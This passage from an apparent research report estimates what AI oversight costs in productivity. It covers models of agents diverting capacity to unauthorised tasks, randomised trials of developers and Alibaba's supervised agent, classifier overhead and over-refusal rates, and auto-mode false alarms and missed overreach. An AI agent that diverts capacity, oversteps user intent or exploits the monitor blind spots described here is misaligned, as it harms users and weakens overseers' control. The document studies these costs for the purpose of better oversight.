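Here ψ is the weight on the unauthorised task's score, b₀ sets how quickly the reward for further diversion shrinks, and m is the share of profit that people expect to keep. That share is below 1 because diversion can cause a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output. This loss becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total.

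Falling wages limit diversion. When agents divert more, staff have a smaller supply of useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. The common loss has the opposite effect because it reduces profits but not the score, so agents divert more if they expect a disaster.

Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the unauthorised score harder to earn. Verification of intensity v multiplies the weight ψ by e^(−v) and costs κ × v² ÷ 2, where κ scales the cost. Each extra unit of verification therefore costs more than the last and removes less of the original weight.

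In Pinter's numerical example, owners buy enough verification to cut the weight by 56%, which costs them about 37 cents for every dollar they spend on AI capacity. Agents still divert 37% of that capacity. Without verification, the same equations give 62% diversion and about 9% less output.

In this model, more verification reduces diversion but does not necessarily make people better off. Each owner decides how much verification to buy based on current wages. When all owners buy more, useful AI work expands, and firms competing for the same number of workers drive up wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents return to it less than the owners expected, and the owners get less than they paid for. If there were no risk of a common loss, everyone would gain if all owners cut verification slightly.

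When that risk is present, verification also protects other firms, a benefit no owner takes into account. This benefit can be larger or smaller than the wage effect. Putting the example's values into Pinter's formulas shows that it is larger there, so slightly more verification would raise welfare.

The benefit is clearer when money moves from AI capacity to verification. An owner who has balanced the two gets the same useful work from the last dollar spent on each, so moving a dollar leaves useful output unchanged at first, while agents divert less. This lowers the risk of a common loss, and everyone gains. In the example, the gain is about twice that from adding the same amount of verification without cutting capacity. There would be no gain if diversion carried no common risk. The result applies only to small shifts away from what owners would choose, so it does not justify moving half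 of an AI budget into verification.

Pinter set the baseline model's main parameters using assessments from four AI models rather than estimating them from data. Each AI model gave three assessments of how much capacity agents would divert, how likely a common loss would be over a year if they diverted 10%, and how much income would survive such a loss. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. They also supplied more adverse scenarios, two of which imply chances of about 68% and 83%.

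The diversion estimates are opinions from AI models, the same kind of system whose behaviour is in question. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and notes that low diversion was largely an input to it. The AI models' answers include no figures for the cost of verification, and the 37% diversion in the verification example is far above their central estimates. The economic model also leaves out some oversight costs, since it assumes that verification causes no delay, raises no false alarms and blocks no useful work.

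### Paying reviewers to stay attentive

In both models, a firm can buy checking at a known price. Attention is harder to buy, because an employer can often see whether a result was right but not whether the reviewer looked at it properly. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this problem gets worse as AI improves. According to a partly AI-generated article in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, they argue that reviewers must make an effort to examine output that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply.

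*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of getting any steady effort from a reviewer grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

A simple case shows why. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for every correct result. Careful review raises the chance of a correct result only when the AI has made an error and the reviewer catches it. The reviewer will therefore make the effort only if

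bonus ≥ cost of effort ÷ (AI error rate × share of errors caught).

Let careful review cost the reviewer $10 of effort and catch 80% of errors, and let each missed error cost the firm $5,000:

| AI error rate | Loss avoided per result | Cost of effort | Bonus needed per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 | $10 | $125 |
| 1% | $40 | $10 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | $4 | $10 | $12,500 |

At a 10% error rate, the firm can pay the bonus and still gain from review. At 1%, review is still worth four times the effort it takes, but the firm would have to pay $1,250 for every correct result, even though the AI got nearly all of those right without review, so the firm will give up a check that was worth making. At 0.1%, careful review costs more than it saves under any pay scheme.

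Most of this increase comes from how the employer pays. If the employer paid only for errors caught, each bonus would be just as large, but payments would be rare and the average cost would stay at $10 per result. But at a 0.1% error rate, a reviewer would earn $12,500 about once in 1,250 results. Few people would accept that as a wage, and reviewers would have a reason to report errors that did not exist. Planting known errors would make the rewards more regular, but someone would have to produce convincing ones, and reviewers would have to spend time on them.

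Salaries, professional pride and the fear of dismissal also keep people attentive, though an article in Knowledge at Wharton expresses doubt that professional norms are enough when AI rarely fails. According to the article, firms may respond by delaying better AI, by relying on AI alone and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

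Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model of investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer must pay more to make effort worthwhile. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers who misjudge what an AI system can do may put their effort in the wrong places, so a better system does not always improve results.

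Some experimental evidence suggests that reviewers need an incentive to be attentive. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without enough incentive to check an AI's recommendations tended to accept them, even when their own judgement would have been better. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but participants completed fewer tasks. The bonuses also led some people to rely less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were. An employer who pays for more attention may therefore get slower work and some new mistakes. Inattention from weak incentives is separate from alert fatigue, since it can arise when a reviewer has very little to do.

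### Whether oversight is a deduction

Subtracting oversight costs from the gross gain assumes that an unchecked system would have delivered the whole gain. If some unchecked results are wrong, part of that gain was never available.

For the seven-hour task at 90% acceptance, review and redoing cut the apparent saving from 415 minutes to 313, so oversight appears to cost 102 minutes. But one unchecked result in ten is a failure, and each failure costs someone time later:

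| Time lost to an uncaught failure | True saving without review (minutes) | Saving with review (minutes) | Effect of review (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 415 | 313 | −102 |
| 7 hours | 373 | 313 | −60 |
| 17 hours | 313 | 313 | 0 |
| 35 hours | 205 | 313 | +108 |

If failures do no harm, oversight reduces the time saved by the full 102 minutes. If a failure only means that someone has to redo the task later, 42 of those minutes would have been lost anyway, so the net loss from oversight is the hour spent reading. If each failure would lose the firm 17 hours, review saves as much time as it takes. Above that, it increases what the firm produces.

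Catalini and colleagues call verification a "primary production technology". Their model assumes this, so it cannot prove it. In the model, total effective labour is the product of two inputs, each raised to a power: human steering and verification, and routine work. With no human oversight, output is zero however many agents a firm runs. If the two inputs had equal weight, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work would raise effective labour only tenfold.

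Pinter's model does not assume its result in this way. Firms in it can produce without verification, and the 9% loss of output in the example comes from the capacity that agents divert. Part of the oversight cost goes to preserving production that owners would otherwise lose, and part goes to protecting against a common loss.

Whether oversight appears to reduce productivity gains also depends on who bears the harm from failures. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a firm weighs its verification spending against the share of the damage it must pay for. It spends more when it is liable for more of the damage and when it runs more agents, and less when the agents are better aligned. Suppose the firm's clients lose 35 hours to each uncaught failure. Review then saves 108 minutes per task overall, but the firm itself loses 102 minutes per task.

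The table assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If an hour of review catches only half of them, an uncaught failure must waste more than 27 hours for review to save time overall. If it catches one in ten, the threshold is 107 hours. A reviewer who approves everything adds an hour to each task without preventing any failures. Reviewers can also reject good work. Rejecting one good result in twenty would add about 19 minutes of needless rework to the average task, plus any time the result spends waiting for review.

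The argument for treating oversight as an input is strong where failures are costly and reviewers catch most of them, but weak for routine approvals of low-risk work. It also weakens as AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers have fewer failures to catch and find it harder to stay attentive. A forecaster needs to know how many hours the checks take, how often they catch a failure, and what those failures would have cost.

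Forecasts of AI productivity gains can double count the losses from errors. A forecaster can start from unchecked output and subtract the harm from its errors, or start from checked output and subtract the cost of checking and repairs. Subtracting both the full harm and the full cost of the checks that prevent it would understate the net gain.

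## Randomised trials of people working with AI

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, and then measure how long the work takes or how much people finish. Time spent reading, testing and correcting the AI's output normally counts, so the result is a net gain. GDPval's savings, by contrast, are calculated rather than measured in a trial. The share of oversight costs a trial captures depends on whose time the researchers record and when they stop recording.

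### METR's trial of experienced developers

The trial most relevant to checking AI output comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

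The developers listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each job. They completed 246 jobs averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

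The developers took 19% longer to complete jobs when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, a smaller share went to writing code and looking things up, while 9% went to reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% to waiting for the AI, and some to writing prompts. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

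On the 119-minute job, those shares come to about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without them, the job would still have taken about 103 minutes, so they account for most of the slowdown but not all of it. The 9% for review probably understates the time spent checking the AI's work, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, even for code the AI had written.

The widely cited 19% slowdown is uncertain. It refers to the time for a typical job, and when Lijo re-analysed the data, total hours rose by 24%. With a method better suited to so few developers, the interval around the 19% just includes zero. Nobody did the same job both with and without AI, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the jobs.

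Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their result. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and the researchers thought AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The study tested early-2025 tools with developers who needed little help, so its result is a poor guide to the effects of late-2026 agents.

### The follow-up

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

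METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

A trial can miss large time savings if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and two take twenty hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long jobs, the trial will show no saving. METR thinks the real bias is smaller than in this example, since most developers and most tasks were unaffected, but it expects the true time savings to be larger than its estimates.

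Some of the problem may date back to the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour for the second experiment, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

Agents also made tasks harder to time. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some struggled to say how long each task had taken them. A study of oversight needs this information, because when a person supervises three agents at once, the time they spend on each is much less than the elapsed time.

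### Trials that found savings

In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished in 56% less time. Becker and colleagues point out that the programmers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass. Checking therefore took almost no effort, whereas METR's developers had to satisfy the standards of a large project and a colleague who would review the code.

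A larger set of trials, three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, measured output in ordinary work. Access to AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, which fits METR's result. But a higher count of completed tasks doesn't always mean that more work was done, because developers with AI may split the same work into smaller pieces.

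Noy and Zhang (2023) asked 453 professionals to write short documents, such as press releases and reports. ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised grades by 18%, according to Lijo's summary of the published trials. The measured time included any checking the writers chose to do before handing in their work.

People can choose to do too little. In a trial with management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked one task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly:

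| Group | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and advice on prompting | 26.2 | 60.0% |

The consultants given advice on prompting saved the most time but also got the most answers wrong. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer later would take less than about 48 minutes, which is longer than the task took without GPT-4. On other tasks, which suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were 25% faster and did better work.

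Results in customer support also depend on the worker's skill. The best-known study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, was not randomised and followed a firm as it phased in an AI assistant. Less skilled workers resolved 30% more problems an hour, while the most skilled became little or no faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that top performers worked faster with AI assistance but gave worse service.

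### A supervised AI agent at Alibaba

In all these trials, AI helped a person who remained in charge of the work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that dealt with Alibaba's customers by itself while a worker supervised. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 of the workers supervised the agent on standard problems and handled all other chats themselves, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The paper appeared in May 2026, but the experiment took place in August 2024, so the agent was much older than those now on sale.

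Chats on standard problems became about 15.5% shorter. (The paper's figure of 16.8% is a logarithmic coefficient.) Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

The agent finished only 35% of its chats alone. Wang and colleagues compared each outcome with similar chats that people had handled from the start:

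| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 |
| Worker decided to take over | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a problem the agent could not solve | 44% | +21% | No clear change |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 |

The gap between the first row and the others can't be read as the effect of human intervention, because takeovers were not randomly assigned. Chats that went wrong may have been harder in ways the matching missed, and many would have failed without a takeover. The table does suggest that late intervention leads to worse results. The conversation was usually well advanced by the time the software flagged an upset customer, and workers who took over at that point sent fewer messages than in other takeovers.

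Chat length also does not measure labour time, because these workers handled about three chats at once. Nobody timed how long they spent watching the agent. If watching had taken much of their attention, their other chats should have slowed down, but those became about 2% shorter and received slightly higher ratings. Supervision therefore seems to have taken less effort than the agent saved. But Alibaba did not save on wages in the short run, because it paid workers by the chat whether or not the agent did the work.

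Standard problems made up only 5.8% of all chats, and chat length fell by about 3% overall. If standard and other chats last about equally long, roughly two thirds of that reduction came from chats the agent was not involved in. A forecaster who applied the 15% to the whole service would overstate the effect fivefold.

### Which oversight costs trials include

A trial usually captures the user's own checking and misses most other kinds of oversight:

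| Trial | What the researchers measured | User's own checking | Colleagues' review | Later repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's developers | Developer's working time | Included | Left out | Included if a reviewer asked for them |
| Copilot, web server | Time to finish the program | Included | None needed | Left out |
| Copilot, field experiments | Number of tasks completed | Included indirectly | Mostly left out | Mostly left out |
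| ChatGPT, writing | Time to finish a document | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Alibaba's agent | Length of each chat | Takeovers included, watching only indirectly | Left out | Repeat contacts counted separately |

METR's trial covers more of the review process than most. Developers recorded the time they worked both before and after a colleague reviewed the code, so the 19% slowdown includes the changes that reviewers requested. Lijo found that these changes took 14.9 minutes per job with AI allowed and 9.7 without, though the difference could be due to chance. The 19% doesn't include the time reviewers spent. They may have had more to read when AI was allowed, because developers then wrote 47% more lines of code for a job of the same expected length.

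Field experiments that count completed tasks capture the time developers spend checking AI code, because that time is no longer available for other tasks. They may miss the time colleagues spend reviewing the code, or that time may even distort the result. If 26% more tasks reach reviewers and each takes as long to review as before, the reviewers' workload also rises by 26%. If some of those reviewers are in the group without AI, they complete fewer tasks of their own, which makes AI's advantage look larger than it is. Firms' own records are a better source of evidence on the queues that form when a whole team adopts AI.

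Trials usually omit costs that fall outside the measured work, such as security monitoring, sandbox upkeep, repairs made months after the trial ends, and the gains lost where AI use is barred. Much of the work can fall outside an AI system's remit, as in the Alibaba experiment, where the company kept the agent off 94% of chats. It did so because those chats needed human judgement, and the results do not show how many the agent could have handled.

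Most trials also compare AI under ordinary checking with no AI. To measure an oversight cost, researchers would have to compare ordinary checking with less checking of the same AI. Even with the time shares from the screen recordings, they cannot split METR's 19% slowdown into a gross gain and an oversight cost, because developers might have spent longer on repairs if they had skipped their reviews.

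A forecast that starts from trial results therefore already accounts for the user's checking, but usually not for colleagues' time, monitoring or the work AI is not allowed to do. Trial results also reflect only the checking that participants chose to do. If an employer requires more checking than the consultants did in their trial, the time saved will be smaller and the work will probably be better.

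### Trials that vary the checking itself

Researchers have seldom randomised the amount of oversight and measured the effect on productivity. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) comes close. Participants supervised a simulated AI agent that edited images, managed a shopping cart or played a cooking game. They confirmed its work either at points along the way or only at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and mistakes, so the main difference was when and how often people checked.

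More frequent checks do not necessarily make a task longer. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in the second of ten steps and every later step depends on that one. A user who checks only at the end has to have nine steps redone, while one who also checks after the fifth step has to have only four redone. The extra check saves time on average if it takes less time than redoing five steps, multiplied by the chance of such a mistake. In a simulation, however, errors have no real consequences, and participants do not have to explain them to a client.

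*Think Before You Accept* (2026) is a randomised trial of a different kind of checking. Some students had to justify each AI writing suggestion in writing before accepting it, while others only had to choose which suggestions to use. The researchers wanted to know whether students accept suggestions uncritically, which concerns the benefit of checking more than the working time it takes.

Other experiments vary the help people get when checking AI output. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged whether AI answers were correct, with each of three groups given a different kind of supporting information. The researchers excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used that information. This makes sense for comparing the aids, but it removes the people who skip checks, and an employer would need to know how many there are. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*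 (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing users what an agent had done. People using the existing detailed display missed small but important errors, and a new design reduced the time users spent finding errors. Review time depends partly on the software, so a figure measured with one interface may not apply to another.

Evidence about the newest agents is even scarcer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight research it draws on predates agents that work on long tasks. In a report on AI use among technical workers, METR (2026) observes that most relevant experiments other than its own date from 2024 or earlier. It adds that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to do the comparison tasks without AI.

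A trial of oversight itself would avoid that expense, since every participant could use AI. Researchers would randomise how much review each task received, record how much time everyone involved spent, and have independent experts look for errors afterwards without knowing which tasks had received more review. The trial would have to be large. Lijo calculates that a trial the size of METR's first one can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference in working time would take about 1,350 tasks and, if each developer did as many tasks as in METR's trial, nearly 90 developers. An approval rule that added 10% to the time spent on every task would be expensive for a large firm, but most trials of METR's size would fail to detect the effect.

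## Measured costs of monitoring, sandboxes and approval requests

Developers can measure the overhead of an automated safeguard by running the same model on the same traffic with the safeguard on and off. Trials of workers lack this direct comparison with less oversight. The method also mostly separates the overhead of safety from that of quality control, because these safeguards ignore ordinary errors. Published figures use different units, such as extra computing, delay, refused requests and interruptions. Many come from companies that built the safeguards and have an interest in reporting low figures.

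### Computing power and refused requests

The best-documented example is a set of classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen conversations for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that could have been due to chance.

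Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that generation of classifiers with three newer designs:

| System | How it works | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | One classifier reads requests and a smaller one reads answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads each answer together with the request | 150 | 0.038% |
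| Two-stage system | A small classifier reads everything and passes on about 10% to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | A probe screens everything and passes on about 5.5% to a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A probe is a short calculation on numbers that the model already produces while it writes an answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

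Most of the saving comes from using the larger classifier less often. In the two-stage system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one, so the average is 1/3 + 10%, or 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute, which leaves only the larger classifier's 5.5%. That is about an eighth of 43%, in line with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

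Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system uses roughly 1% as much computing as serving Claude Opus 4.0. The table's figures imply a similar 0.8%, which is 3.5% of the original 23.7%. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less computing. By Leike's percentage measure, this part of the alignment tax fell from about 24% to about 1% in a year. The newer system was also safer, since human testers found serious weaknesses in it less than a third as often as in the older one.

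The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for the older system, which would make the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs also refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% is the share of all requests refused in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so it may include some correct refusals.

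One refusal in 2,000 requests is a small burden on average, but it probably falls more heavily on some users. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist may get many more refusals than an accountant. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how much each refusal matters, since some users can rephrase the question and others have to give up on the task.

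### Added delay

Automated checks usually take milliseconds. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) timed separate safety classifiers at 50 to 90 milliseconds per request on a consumer graphics card. A probe that shared the main model's computation added about 4 milliseconds.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) compared twelve classifiers, which took about 5 to 53 milliseconds per prompt. The classifiers processed prompts in large batches, so these times indicate how much traffic one machine can handle rather than how long a user waits. The most accurate classifier took 25 milliseconds, while the slowest had the second-lowest accuracy score.

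A person chatting with a model would hardly notice a 90-millisecond delay. The same delay on each of 1,000 consecutive actions would cause an agent to lose 90 seconds, which is still less than a wait of a few minutes for one human approval.

Safeguards that change an answer while the model is writing it can add more delay. In a test of *SafeRI* (2026), a safeguard of this kind for models that process images and text, answers took 8.9 seconds on average, 18.7% longer than the 7.5 seconds without it. A version that intervened all the time took 5 seconds because it tended to give short, safe replies. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so these figures don't measure the delay a safeguard adds to ordinary work.

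Monitoring long tasks can require much more computing. After problems with a model that works for hours or days, OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that evaluates whole sessions rather than single actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the monitor can stop a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI called the first version "deliberately conservative" and later tuned it to interrupt less, but did not publish how often it interrupts or how much computing it uses.

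The amount of computation a monitor needs depends on how much of the session it rereads. If it went back to the beginning after every action, it would read 5,050 actions' worth of text in a 100-action session and 20,100 in a 200-action session, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the computation. Developers can avoid much of this by storing earlier computations or giving the monitor less to read. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and it skips routine steps such as reading files or editing them inside the project.

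### Fewer permission requests

Sandboxes and automatic approval both reduce how often an agent has to stop and ask for permission. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, which means about 89% fewer interruptions for the same amount of work.

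These figures measure the number of interruptions, not the time they take. If each of the 100 requests took ten seconds to read and approve, sandboxing would save the developer 14 minutes. The saving would be larger if the agent often had to wait while the developer was in a meeting, and smaller if the developer approved requests without reading them.

Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). This is the closest figure to a measured effect on output, but it doesn't come from a randomised trial. Developers who choose auto mode may already rely more on agents, and more pull requests may not mean more finished work, as in the Copilot field experiments.

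By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. Auto mode therefore saves less time than it would if everyone had been answering every approval request.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that needs little computing can still be expensive if people have to examine everything it flags. The daily cost is

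review hours = actions per day × share wrongly flagged × minutes per alert ÷ 60.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and a person spends five minutes on each alert. Reviewing the 1,000 daily alerts would take about 83 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people. The five minutes is an assumption, since none of the developers' reports above includes a measured time per alert.

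The next table shows how the total changes with better monitoring, and what it would be at the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode:

| Case | Share wrongly flagged | Alerts per day | Review hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 |
| Flag rate falls tenfold | 0.01% | 100 | 8 |
| A second model dismisses 95% of alerts | 0.005% | 50 | 4 |
| Auto mode's quick filter alone | 8.5% | 85,000 | 7,083 |
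| Auto mode's quick filter and slower check | 0.4% | 4,000 | 333 |

The last two rows use rates that Anthropic measured on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning. This second check removed about 95% of the false alarms.

Whether 83 hours is a lot depends on how much time the agents save. Spread over a million actions, it comes to 0.3 seconds per action. If each action saved a person ten seconds, the agents would save about 2,780 hours a day before review, and false alarms would use up 3% of that. At auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4%, they would use up 12%. With the quick filter alone, reviewing alerts would take two and a half times as long as the agents saved.

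Adding a second check also makes the system miss more cases of agents overstepping. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick filter missed 6.6% of them, and both checks together missed 17%. In published tests of trusted monitoring and other AI-control protocols, which limit the harm an untrusted model could do, added safety likewise usually reduced usefulness somewhat.

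Missing a few more dangerous actions can be worthwhile if it makes the others easier to find. Suppose ten of the million actions are dangerous. The quick filter alone would catch about nine, but a reviewer would have to read roughly 9,000 alerts to find each one. Using both checks would catch about eight, and the reviewer would have to read about 480 alerts for each. A reviewer is more likely to notice a real problem in the shorter list.

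### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Claude Code avoids most of this review by having the agent handle false alarms. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed, so a false alarm adds one retry. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

If no user is present, the session ends at that point with the task unfinished. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 false alarms after about 5,000 checked actions on average, so false alarms should rarely end a short job. But they may cluster, because an agent whose task legitimately requires deleting old records may trigger the same block repeatedly.

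The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of work. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, reports that auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%) in a stress test of 128 difficult scenarios. The website is a secondary source and the scenarios were not typical work. Still, a company whose agents mostly manage servers and databases should expect more false alarms than Anthropic found among its own employees' ordinary actions.

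Block rates from real companies are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include at least one blocked action, and presents this as evidence that auto mode works without slowing down legitimate tasks. But at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm even if the agent did nothing wrong. To know how much the blocks disrupted work, Gusto would have to check how many were mistakes and how many tasks failed because of them.

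### Reviewers who get tired

The calculation of 83 hours assumes that reviewers are as careful with the last alert of the day as with the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens if they are not. The paper uses 125 actions by coding agents, mostly hard cases. Turan labelled them by hand and judged 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model scored the actions for risk, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer.

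The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews passes a set capacity. After that,

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity),

and the chance never falls below 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Sending every action to this reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds of them:

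| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review would be safest if the reviewer never tired, but reviewing low-risk actions leaves less attention for dangerous ones. When the actions with the lowest risk scores skip review, some dangerous ones get through, though up to a point the reviewer makes up for this by catching more of the rest.

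This is a model run on scored data, not a study of people. Turan assumed how attention declines and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The best share of actions to review also depends on how many of them are dangerous. Two thirds of the actions in this set were, whereas most of what a coding agent does is routine, so the safest share to review in ordinary work is probably well below 64%.

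Turan also found that reviewers may disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When three AI personas labelled the same 125 actions, a cautious one judged 45 safe and a pragmatic one judged 87 safe. People might disagree more or less than these personas. A company that adopts the cautious persona's view will record fewer false alarms from the same monitor, but its reviewers will spend just as long on the alerts.

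In a published study, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not what the study was about. They caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

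The decline fits Turan's assumption, but Turan's reviewer starts by catching everything, while most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests. Inattention mattered more than fatigue for these testers. They worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so developers at work may be more careful.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task, which suggests that they pay attention selectively. Reviewing a plan involves one meaningful decision instead of dozens of trivial ones, so replacing most permission requests with plan reviews could save time and prevent more mistakes. However, a user who approves a plan can't foresee every action that follows.

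*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that organisations rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Turan's model implies that splitting the 125 reviews between two people, each with a capacity of 25, would reduce the share of dangerous actions missed from 57% to roughly a quarter. The total review time would stay the same, but the company would need a second qualified person.

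### What cheaper computing would change

Cheaper computing would lower the price of classifiers, probes and monitoring models, but not necessarily their percentage overhead, because the model they protect would also become cheaper to run. Anthropic's overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% mainly because its researchers reduced the amount of computing per conversation. Faster chips would also shorten the delays, which are already small for most checks.

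Computing is so much cheaper than labour that companies have good reason to add automated checks before involving a person. GDPval's expert reviewers cost about $47 an hour, so a five-minute review of an alert would cost about $4. Suppose a second model spent ten cents on each of the 1,000 alerts in the starting case and dismissed 95% of them. The company would pay $100 for computing and save 79 hours of labour, worth more than $3,700.

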